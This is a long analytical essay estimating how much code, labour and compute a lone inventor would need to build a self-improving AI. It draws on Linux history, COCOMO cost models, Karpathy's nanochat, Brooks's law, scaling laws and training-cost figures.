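In 1950 Alan Turing estimated the labour needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, about half of what he allowed for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He was then writing about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that at that rate about sixty workers could finish in fifty years (3,000 person-years) "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

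Turing wanted a quicker method and proposed what he called a child machine. Programmers would write something like the mind of a child and then educate it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's, and the early child machines to be bad. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. This resembles evolution, except that an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause and fix it. Turing had already built one such machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

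Modern AI follows Turing's second plan. GPT-3's 175 billion learned numbers take up 2.8 trillion binary digits, which would take people more than eight million person-years to write at Turing's pace. A training program set them instead. The amount a lone inventor would have to write therefore depends on the size of that program, the child machine. Turing's remark about the wastepaper basket still applies, because the number of failed versions can't be inferred from the length of the finished program.

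### The Linux argument

The LessWrong commenter who compared AGI to Linux in 2009 noted that Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, had personally written only about 2 per cent of its kernel, the central program that manages a computer's hardware for other programs. asciilifeform, by contrast, suspected that the missing key to AGI would be short enough to fit on a T-shirt.

Even if the key idea is that small, the inventor still has to write a program that reaches the self-improvement threshold, and that is the program to compare with Linux. It could be much smaller than the finished superintelligence but still much larger than the key idea.

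The 2 per cent figure dates from 2006 and describes Torvalds's share of the code in the kernel. Later counts measure his share of new changes instead, and they are all low. Internet News' *Who Writes Linux?* (2008) puts it at 0.6 per cent. By the project's 25th anniversary he was signing off only 0.2 per cent of patches, according to *Linus Torvalds Reflects on 25 Years of Linux*. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted 2,141 developers who contributed to the version released in February 2026. The busiest made 3.2 per cent of the changes, and Torvalds wasn't in the top twenty. So the commenter was right that other people wrote nearly all of Linux.

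But 2 per cent of Linux is a lot of code, about 86,000 of the kernel's 4.29 million lines in 2004. One person can evidently write a program of that size while also managing everyone else's contributions.

The Linux kernel had passed 43 million lines by July 2026, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). More than half of those lines are drivers, which let the kernel work with particular devices, and hardware companies write many of them. Linux needs so many drivers because it has to support everything from phones and supercomputers to decades-old sound cards. A first AGI has to run on only one kind of machine, so it would need far fewer.

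The early history of Linux is more encouraging for a lone inventor than its present size. The first version, 0.01, appeared in 1991 and had 10,239 lines, according to the Linux Foundation's *Anniversary of First Linux Kernel Release*. By December of that year, programmers could use Linux to build Linux. One person, Linus Torvalds, had taken the program far enough for others to continue it, which is roughly what the inventor of a seed AI would have to do in this scenario. But thousands of human programmers then expanded Linux to millions of lines, whereas a seed AI would have to do the equivalent work by itself.

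### What a line of code costs

Carmack told Dallas Innovates that he expected the program for AGI to be a few tens of thousands of lines long, "something that one person could write". The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million lines and Twitter about 20 million, he said, more than anyone could type in what remained of a lifetime. Besides the argument from DNA, he cited GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-folding program AlphaFold. He said the source code of each runs to thousands of lines, though all of them depend on a large supporting ecosystem. He conceded that "the smart money" was still on a team.

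The software engineer Barry Boehm published a standard way to turn lines into labour in 1981. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, is a curve that he fitted to 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. In its basic form,

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is a little above 1, so a program twice as long takes slightly more than twice the work. For 30,000 lines, 30^1.05 is about 35.6, and multiplying by 2.4 gives 85 person-months, or about 7 years for one person. For 20 million lines, 20,000^1.05 is about 32,800, which gives roughly 79,000 person-months, or 6,600 person-years. One person could therefore write the program well within a career if Carmack is right about its size, but not if AGI needs as much code as a browser.

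Typing accounts for very little of the 6,600 years. At 40 characters a line and 300 characters a minute, one person could type 20 million lines in about 22 years of full-time work. The rest of the time goes to deciding what to write, finding out why it doesn't work, and keeping it consistent with everyone else's code.

The formula's constants depend on the type of project. *Constructive Cost Model*, a set of lecture slides adapted from Allan Caine, gives 2.4 and 1.05 for stable projects of 2,000 to 50,000 lines with little innovation, and 3.6 and 1.20 for large, innovative projects under severe constraints. An AGI like the one Carmack describes would be small but innovative, so neither pair fits well. The table shows results for both, but it applies the second pair to programs much smaller than those it was intended for.

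| Program | Lines | Person-years, easy setting | Person-years, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, a small chatbot | 8,304 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Carmack's AGI, taken as 30,000 lines | 30,000 | 7 | 18 |
| Linux kernel, 2004 | 4.29 million | 1,300 | 6,900 |
| A program the size of Twitter's | 20 million | 6,600 | 43,500 |

Wheeler (2004) ran into the same problem in *The Linux Kernel*. Ingo Molnar, a kernel developer, had used Wheeler's line-counting tool to estimate that rebuilding Linux would take about 1,300 person-years. Wheeler replied that this treated a kernel as an average application. He used an intermediate setting and adjusted for the difficulty of kernels and the skill of their developers, which more than tripled the estimate to 4,529 person-years.

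Boehm's projects are also old. His programmers worked without today's languages and libraries, and without the AI agents that now write much of the code at the leading laboratories, so the estimates are too high for a modern project. But they also leave out some work. Wheeler mentions that Linux developers often hold a "bake-off", in which several people build competing solutions and the project keeps the best one, and his estimate doesn't count the work on the others. Such work goes into Turing's wastepaper basket, and research produces far more of it than ordinary engineering does.

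### A complete program and what it borrows

We can check Carmack's claim about size directly against existing chatbots. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spent years writing the shortest possible versions of the programs behind them. His *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in 200 lines of plain Python with no outside libraries. The code turns text into numbers, defines the network, works out how each of the network's numbers affects its errors, and repeatedly adjusts those numbers. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) quotes a note at the top of the file that describes the code as the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency."

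The efficiency matters a great deal, however. The cheapest chatbot that Karpathy offers takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Plain Python might manage ten million a second, so training would take about 127,000 years. A rented machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips does it in just under four hours. Much of the speedup comes from the chips, but a programmer can only use their speed through other software, including drivers that control the chips, compilers that translate programs into their instructions, and libraries of carefully tuned arithmetic. Together with the operating system, these make up the software stack, the layers of existing software on which a new program runs.

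That chatbot is nanochat, whose code covers every stage from raw text to a web page where a user can talk to the result. Karpathy (2025) lists 8,304 lines in 44 files. Willison (2025) notes that the code is mostly Python, using the machine-learning library PyTorch, with a little in the programming language Rust for speed. The program first learns how to divide text into chunks, then trains a network to predict the next chunk, and then trains it further on conversations and test questions. It also scores the model on standard tests.

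Karpathy says talking to its smallest model is like talking to a kindergartener. The model scored about 31 per cent on a broad multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25, and under 8 per cent on school mathematics problems. But making it better takes hardly any extra code. A user changes one number, the count of layers in the network, and the program calculates the other settings. A version that cost about 800 dollars to train beats GPT-2, OpenAI's best model of 2019, though it falls far short of GPT-5.

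So Carmack is right about the core of a language model, and may even have overestimated how much code it needs. But nanochat relies on far more outside material than it contains. The list of outside packages it needs is alone 2,004 lines long. Its training text and sample conversations come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data. Many of its ideas come from modded-nanoGPT, a project that turned training an earlier Karpathy program into a race with a leaderboard. In the 2026 version, Karpathy also thanks Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models, for advice, and another person for help managing proposed changes and discussions. Of all this, only the advice and the help might count against calling nanochat one person's work.

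The Linux Foundation used COCOMO to estimate that Fedora 9, a complete Linux system from 2008 with 204.5 million lines of code, would take almost 60,000 person-years to write. The COCOMO estimate for nanochat is under two person-years. An AI project needs only a fraction of Fedora's 5,547 packages, many of which are office programs and games. But the Fedora estimate doesn't include PyTorch, which was released later and has had thousands of contributors.

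Much of this inherited software is recent. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Software and the Singularity* (2010), a former Microsoft programmer complained that AI code was at the edges of the software stack, and that small teams wrote it or companies kept it to themselves. The programmer also thought that computers were already fast enough for smart software and that the software was holding AI back. The claim about speed now looks wrong, but the complaint about the stack was fair, and companies have since addressed it by giving away their machine-learning libraries. In 2026, a lone inventor can download layers of software that they would have had to write themselves in 2010.

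The more closely a new design resembles existing AI, the more software its inventor can borrow. The free libraries are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, because that is what today's networks mostly do. If Byrnes's missing core of intelligence works in a similar way, its inventor can use them as they are. If it needs a very different kind of calculation, perhaps one in which small parts of the network keep changing at different times, the libraries might run it hundreds of times more slowly than the chips could. The inventor would then have to write some of the lower layers of software too, which takes a different skill from inventing a theory of learning.

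### What grows with scale

Changing one number makes nanochat's model bigger, but only up to what eight chips can handle. Beyond that, programmers have to write more code. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta trained in 2024, has 405 billion learned numbers. At two bytes each they fill 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's chips had 80 gigabytes of memory. Programmers had to split the model across many chips and get the chips to exchange results without leaving most of them idle. Meta combined four of the several ways to split a model.

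Larger clusters also fail more often. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips that worked in step, so one broken part could stop all of them. Its report on the training run lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Eight chips failing at the same rate would be interrupted about once every nine months, so someone running nanochat for an afternoon can ignore the problem. Meta needed software to detect a fault, remove the faulty machine and restart from a saved copy. With that software, engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. This suggests a lone inventor could keep a large cluster running, but would need all this extra code to do it.

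Some of the worst bugs don't stop the training run. The *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes one that Hugging Face staff found while training a model with three billion learned numbers on 384 chips. They had trained it on a trillion chunks of text before they noticed that it was doing worse than an older, smaller model had at the same stage. They suspected the code that split each layer across several chips, one of the few things they had changed. Every chip in a group had started from the same random numbers, when each needed its own. The fix was trivial, but the team had to restart the training from the beginning. Their experiments and debugging took more than half as much computing as the final run.

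The largest companies publish fewer such accounts. In a recorded discussion in April 2025, OpenAI staff described training GPT-4.5, a project that had occupied hundreds of people and that they had begun planning about two years earlier. They had traced several seemingly unrelated errors to a single bug in PyTorch's function for adding up numbers. Software written by other people can contain bugs, and an inventor who doesn't know its lower layers may not know where to look for them.

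In the same discussion, Altman asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. The answer was probably five to ten people. OpenAI had credited hundreds of people with GPT-4, which was only two years old by then. Once a company has built the tools for training at one scale, a handful of people can repeat the job. But that is still more than one person, and the team would have OpenAI's private tools, which a lone inventor can't rent.

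Data preparation and testing grow differently. More text means more rubbish to filter out and more duplicates to find, but public collections already cover much of that work. Tests are harder to reuse. nanochat can use old examinations because its models do badly on them, but a system approaching superintelligence would get full marks on every existing test. Its inventor would have to devise new ones and somehow check the answers.

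All of this work is necessary only if the theory needs a large cluster. If Byrnes is right that one graphics card might be enough, the inventor would need almost none of the code in Meta's report. But even a short theory would need a long program if it took a lot of computing to run.

### What extra people add

Large teams spend part of their effort on coordination. Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system of the 1960s. His best-known lesson from that work, published in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

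In Brooks's example, three programmers have a job that should take them four months, but the first month's work takes two. If the rest of the estimate is right, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager hires two more people. One of the original three then spends a month training them, and the team has to redivide the work from three parts into five. At the end of the third month, the project is about as late as if nobody had joined, and the manager is tempted to hire again. Brooks calls that madness in a passage quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law*. He expects it to produce a worse product, later, than keeping the original three and moving the deadline.

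The reason is partly arithmetical. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang, states that the benefit of dividing up the work grows with the number of programmers, while the effort of coordinating them grows with the square of that number. A team of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Suppose that coordinating each pair takes 1 per cent of one person's time. A team of 200 then loses 199 people's worth of work to coordination and gets as much done as one person working alone.

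With the same communication overhead, ten people do the work of 9.55 and a hundred do the work of about 50, so this does little to help the lone inventor. One person outperforms only a team so large that its members do almost nothing except talk to each other, and a sensible manager would stop hiring long before that. Brooks's law is a warning about late projects and doesn't imply that small teams do worse than individuals.

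Two of his other observations are more useful to the one-person case. Brooks thought that a good system needs a consistent design, and that such a design has to come from one mind or a very few. He also took up the newspaper stories about two programmers in a garage who outdo a large company. His explanation was that they had written a different sort of thing. A program that its author can run costs a third as much as one that strangers can rely on in all conditions, with documentation and thorough testing. Making it work as part of a larger system triples the cost again. Someone building a seed AI needs only the first kind, a program that runs on one set of machines for one user, and so might do the job for a ninth of what a company would spend. (Whether anybody should want a superintelligence to come out of a program without thorough testing is another matter.)

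The latest versions of Linux have more than 2,000 developers and still come out on time. This is consistent with Brooks, because most of those developers never need to talk to each other. Someone writing a sound driver has little to discuss with someone writing a file system. Large companies can split up AI development in a similar way, with separate groups for data, testing and chips. The central learning procedure is harder to split, so a single person is at the smallest disadvantage there.

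One person working alone saves time on meetings but has nobody to give a second opinion on the code. According to Corbet, 56 per cent of the changes in the February 2026 version of Linux named a reviewer. Reviewers are there to catch faults like the one Hugging Face found, which an author can miss even after many readings.

### Programs that one person wrote

Several well-known programs began as the work of one person, and they are about the size Carmack has in mind. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, started TeX in 1977 because he disliked how a printer had set a new edition of one of his books. TeX takes a marked-up text and works out where every letter goes on the page. Knuth expected to finish it during a sabbatical year, but with the fonts and manuals it took him about a decade. The program has roughly 25,000 lines, including a lot of commentary, and the COCOMO estimate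 for that length is about six years. Two of his students, Michael Plass and Frank Liang, had written a prototype, and Liang also devised the method TeX uses to hyphenate words. Most people now use TeX through LaTeX, which Leslie Lamport built on it, and others have added thousands of packages.

QEMU lets a computer run software made for a different type of processor by translating the instructions as it goes. The French programmer Fabrice Bellard released it in 2003 and was the only author of the 2005 paper explaining how it works. More than 200 people now contribute to a typical new version. Bellard later wrote his own library for training neural networks and used it to build a text compressor around a transformer. His work is some evidence that one very good programmer can replace at least part of the stack if a new design requires it.

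The first Bitcoin program came out in January 2009 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, who may have been one person. Nakamoto said in November 2008 that the coding had taken a year and a half. *The New Yorker* put Bitcoin at 31,000 lines in 2011, after other people had worked on it. COCOMO estimates that one person would need more than seven years to write that much, and about three and a half to write half as much. Nakamoto borrowed the cryptography, the database and the windows and buttons from existing libraries. In August 2010 somebody used an arithmetic mistake in the program to create 184 billion bitcoins, far above the intended limit of 21 million. Other users noticed and helped to repair it within hours.

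The first version of Linux was written even faster. COCOMO estimates 28 person-months for its 10,239 lines, and Torvalds released it within nine months of buying the computer he wrote it on. If an exceptional programmer works three times as fast as the formula predicts, Carmack's 30,000 lines would take a little over two years. But these examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a list of brilliant programmers who spent years alone on software that never worked.

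antirez, the programmer who created the database Redis, makes a related point about Torvalds. Writing a kernel is hard, but a lot of people have done it, and what sets Torvalds apart is what happened after he stopped writing code. TeX, QEMU and Bitcoin all needed other people to become what they are now. A seed AI could do without them only if it reached the self-improvement threshold while it was still small enough for its author to manage.

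A more serious difference between these programs and an AGI is that the programmers knew or could work out beforehand what their programs had to do. Torvalds was imitating Unix, which already existed. Bellard had the manuals for the processors that QEMU imitates, and Knuth knew what a well-set page looks like. Nakamoto had to invent the design as well, but could work out on paper what the program was supposed to do. Carmack told Dallas Innovates that in games, rockets and virtual reality he could see a way to what he was aiming for, whereas nobody knows how to make an AGI and "it's not a simple matter of engineering". COCOMO's estimate of seven years for 30,000 lines applies to somebody who already knows what to write.

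Ten complete failures of that length would take 70 years, which is more than a working life. A sensible researcher wouldn't write a whole new program for each attempt, because most experiments change only a small part of it. Karpathy describes working this way on nanochat. He changes something, trains a small model for about five minutes, and checks whether the change helped. If an idea fails, he may have to discard only a few lines of code. The inventor of a new kind of AI could work the same way if results from small models reliably predicted results from large ones. Otherwise, testing each idea would require a full-sized training run, and failed ideas would mostly waste computing time.

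## What the computing power would cost

Estimates of what a lone inventor would pay for one full-sized training run range from a few thousand dollars to several billion. The low estimates assume a learning method that nobody has found yet.

### How hardware became the main expense

The people who imagined a program in a basement mostly thought that computers were fast enough already, or soon would be, and that only the right program was missing. That view was still reasonable in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in a bedroom at his parents' house. After five or six days of training, it recognised objects in photographs far better than any rival program. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Ten years later, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 40 million times as much.

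Companies paid for the increase because they could predict what they would get. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, falls as compute grows. They found a power law:

loss ∝ compute^−0.05

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times. A company could train some small models, draw a line through their losses, and predict fairly well what loss a hundred-million-dollar run would reach. The same law is discouraging for somebody on a small budget, because each further reduction in loss costs several times more than the one before.

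### What the leading companies spend

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold overall. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the largest runs now probably take roughly 3 × 10²⁷, though companies rarely publish exact figures. The cost of a run has grown more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, because chips have improved.

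Most of the research money goes on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on other work, much of it finding out what to train. These figures cover one company in one year, and spending has since grown. Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on training models in 2025, according to an Epoch AI breakdown that draws on press reports. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes the cost of serving customers. OpenAI has committed to about 50 billion dollars for the year, according to Epoch AI.

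A lone inventor can't come close to these budgets, but the handicap in research may be smaller than the gap in spending suggests. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of the compute they would progress 40 per cent more slowly. Suppose a thousand researchers shared OpenAI's 4.5 billion dollars of experiments equally, which is 4.5 million each. An inventor who spends 45,000 dollars a year has a hundredth of that, which amounts to two tenfold cuts. If each cut slows research by 40 per cent, the inventor works at 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent, of the speed of one OpenAI researcher. But nobody asked the researchers about a second cut, and the calculation can only apply to ideas whose value can be seen in a small test.

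### The price of a lifetime's thinking

One way to guess how much compute a general intelligence needs is to ask how much a person's brain uses while growing up. A commenter on Byrnes's post put the brain's computation over a lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and said it would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and about $30,000 five years later. For the cost to fall that fast, chips would have to deliver about 46 per cent more computation per dollar each year. According to Epoch AI, they have delivered 49 per cent more each year since 2023, though in spurts. The price of renting chips may not fall as fast while demand exceeds supply.

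At the commenter's price, one operation costs 200,000 ÷ (3 × 10²³), or about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company would take 10²⁸ operations, which would cost 6.7 billion dollars at that price. Buying a graphics card instead of renting a data centre would be too slow. A card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 95 years for the lifetime's worth of 3 × 10²³ operations, and about 3 million years for Forethought's run.

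The commenter's price is on the low side. Training Karpathy's cheapest chatbot takes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and just under four hours on eight H100 chips, which together rent for about 24 dollars an hour. At that rate, the lifetime's worth of computing would cost about 730,000 dollars. Forethought's run would cost about 24 billion dollars and occupy some 900,000 H100s for a year. At that size, the rule that the inventor may use anything people can rent is of little help, because few suppliers have so many chips and they deal with customers like Google.

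Nobody knows how many operations the brain performs. Joseph Carlsmith, who surveyed the evidence in 2020, thought that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ a second was probably enough to match it. By the commenter's method, twenty years of computing at those rates would cost anywhere from about 4,000 dollars to 40 million. A bigger problem is that a program that learns less efficiently than a brain will learn less from the same amount of compute. OpenAI used almost exactly the commenter's 3 × 10²³ FLOP on GPT-3, and GPT-3 was nothing like an educated adult. The inventor would need a program that learns as efficiently as a brain, and would have to pay for the experiments that led to it. At OpenAI's ratio of ten to one, a 200,000-dollar run means a project of 2 million.

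### Byrnes's graphics card

Byrnes thinks even these figures are too high. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that training the next kind of AI from scratch will take a thousandth of the compute GPT-4 needed, or 2 × 10²² FLOP. He thinks a single gaming card might do it in many months, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. These estimates are not quite consistent, since a card at 10¹⁴ operations a second would need six years to perform 2 × 10²², and ten H100s perform only about 4 × 10²¹ in two weeks. Either way, the run would cost between $3,000 and $50,000, so an inventor with ordinary savings could afford to fail several times.

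The table assumes that a gaming card sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. The last column is for the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It assumes that all of them could work on one job as efficiently as Karpathy's eight do.

| Training run | FLOP | Commenter's price | Karpathy's price | One gaming card | Largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
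| Byrnes's guess, upper figure | 2 × 10²² | $13,000 | $49,000 | 6 years | 38 seconds |
| A human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | $200,000 | $730,000 | 95 years | 10 minutes |
| Forethought's AI researcher | 10²⁸ | $6.7 billion | $24 billion | 3 million years | 7 months |

His main reason is his view of what the cortex computes, which he defends elsewhere. He adds that different learning methods get different results from the same compute. In the 2020 study of scaling, transformers and an older design called the LSTM followed separate curves, so the curve for language models may be a poor guide to a method that differs more from both. He also expects a machine to learn more than a hundred times faster than a child, by running faster and pooling the experience of many copies.

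Speed and copying shorten the wait, but they don't reduce the number of operations. If a person takes twenty years to grow up, 2 × 10²² FLOP is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Byrnes could be right, especially if children spend much of their time on things an AI needn't learn, but that would require the brain to do rather little useful arithmetic.

If he is right, governments watching the giant data centres would miss nearly all of the tens of thousands of competitors he expects. A lone inventor would also not need investors, so nobody would press for an early product.

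One reader replied that the first version of a new method is usually inefficient. The first to work at all might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime. The reader expected somebody with a much bigger cluster to have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes thinks researchers will find most of the savings early, while their systems still look like toys, since nobody would wait through a year-long run when a few months' work could make it much shorter. This is plausible for a method that already runs on toy problems, but GPT-4's designers had the same incentive and still needed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

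The reader also estimated the extra cost of going from human level to well beyond it. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, gained about two to four standard deviations of human playing strength for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to far beyond any human (7.5) would take about 30 to 300 times the compute. If the starting run cost 200,000 dollars, that would be 6 to 60 million dollars. The reader expected real AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held the whole way, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times the compute, or about 8 billion dollars, unless the program found cheaper ways to improve itself.

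### Where the savings have come from

Training a model to a given ability takes less compute as methods improve. This is called algorithmic progress, and one well-known estimate is that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing one innovation at a time from small models and measuring how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for a factor of less than ten. Most of the remainder came from changes that save more compute as models grow, chiefly the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

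In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses these results to argue that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since the transformer arrived, or about 30 per cent a year. He checks this against nanochat, with which Karpathy can now match GPT-2 for 73 dollars. OpenAI paid about 43,000 dollars to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold drop in cost might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. The split is guesswork, and Byrnes says he has never trained a language model.

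Byrnes cares about this because of what it implies for a new kind of AI. If a learning method normally needs thousands of person-years of small improvements to become efficient, a lone inventor would have only the inefficient version. If researchers can quickly get a method close to its maximum efficiency, one person might too. He thinks the history of language models supports the second view, though he doesn't call it strong evidence. The 600-fold saving helps a lone inventor either way, because other people did nearly all the work and made it freely available.

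Data is the one item on his list that still takes large numbers of people to produce. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that better data explains much of what forecasters credit to algorithms. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts, and an inventor who did the same would no longer be working alone. Human feedback is less of an obstacle. In 2022 OpenAI trained a forerunner of ChatGPT on people's rankings of its answers to about 33,000 prompts. At five minutes a prompt, one person could do the ranking in 2,750 hours, or less than a year and a half of full-time work. The inventor could also have an existing model do the ranking. A system that learned mainly from its own experience, as Byrnes expects, would need little expert-written material or human feedback.

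### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) is the most detailed public record of recent progress in training. In it, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. The scores cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model has read the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of 40 per cent, its loss on that word is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The published score is the average loss over the whole sample. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the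 right answer.

Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

A drop like that could come from better methods or from more compute, and OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much compute each model took. Under Kaplan's 2020 power law, going from 0.91 to 0.76 with no change in method would take roughly (0.91 ÷ 0.76)²⁰, or about 37 times the compute. The law describes older models reading web text, and it may not carry over exactly to OpenAI's code. At fivefold growth a year, the leading companies reach a 37-fold increase in a little over two years, so hardware alone could explain the size of the drop, but not its timing. The LessWrong user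 gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once.

There are other reasons for caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's own curve in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

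Somebody who starts from a downloaded model can get real improvements from that later stage without paying for pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of ability still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall. Pretraining itself has sped up at a company that had both new methods and enormous amounts of hardware, which is weak evidence that a person with only the methods could have done the same.

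### A very small model

The Tiny Recursive Model is the best recent example of one person doing a lot with little compute. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published it as sole author in October 2025. The network has 7 million learned numbers, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratchpad several times and then revises the draft.

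Jolicoeur-Martineau tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The model solved about 45 per cent of the first version and 8 per cent of the harder second version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest language models of the time, solved 37 per cent and 5 per cent. Training took a few days on four H100 GPUs, which anyone can rent for that long for less than a thousand dollars.

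The result shows that a better-suited design can beat a system thousands of times its size, and that one person can find such a design, though Jolicoeur-Martineau did so by simplifying an earlier model by a team at another company. It doesn't show that general intelligence is cheap to build. The network can't read a sentence, and it needed separately trained copies for Sudoku and mazes. For ARC-AGI, the training data included the worked examples from the test puzzles, along with up to a thousand altered copies of each. Making the network deeper made it worse, because it began to memorise its small training set. General language models have since overtaken it by a wide margin on both versions of ARC-AGI.

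### Who gains from cheaper training

A method that makes training a thousand times cheaper helps everyone who knows it. A lone inventor would wait two weeks for the result of one training run like Byrnes's, while the largest data centre could do more than 2,000 such runs a day, testing a different variation each time.

Many improvements also help big projects more than small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A lone inventor who tried it at the smaller size could easily mistake the 10 per cent gain for noise, and might well discard one of the field's most valuable ideas.

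The cost of matching an existing AI system falls faster than the cost of building the first one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an ability some model already has will fall about twentyfold in the next year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 200. If the twentyfold rate held for three years, matching Forethought's 6.7-billion-dollar run would cost about 830,000 dollars. One person might manage that, but three years after a company had done it. Part of the saving would come from training on the first system's output, so somebody would first have to pay the full price of building that system.

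Running a model is even cheaper, and Epoch AI finds that models small enough for a personal computer match the best models' abilities less than a year later. That helps an inventor who wants to use AI, but it is weak evidence of what it costs to train something new.

An inventor who kept a more efficient method secret could match a company with less computing power, because the company would be running a worse program. Forethought estimates that human learning is about 10,000 times more efficient than the 10²⁸-FLOP AI in its analysis. If only the inventor closed that gap, they could spend 4 million dollars a year and match a company spending 40 billion, Anthropic's current rate. With 40,000 dollars a year, the inventor would need a program a million times more efficient than the company's.

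## Whether the program could take over its own improvement

A lone inventor with a theory, a working program and enough chips would still be a long way from superintelligence. At an AI company, hundreds of researchers turn a first version into a much better one, but in the one-person scenario the program does that work itself. Once it passes the self-improvement threshold, each version designs the next, so the inventor's limited time no longer matters.

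### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this idea into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives it as

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent. Suppose each researcher supplies one unit of effort a year and each step of improvement takes five units. One person then makes a step every five years, while a company of a thousand researchers makes 200 a year.

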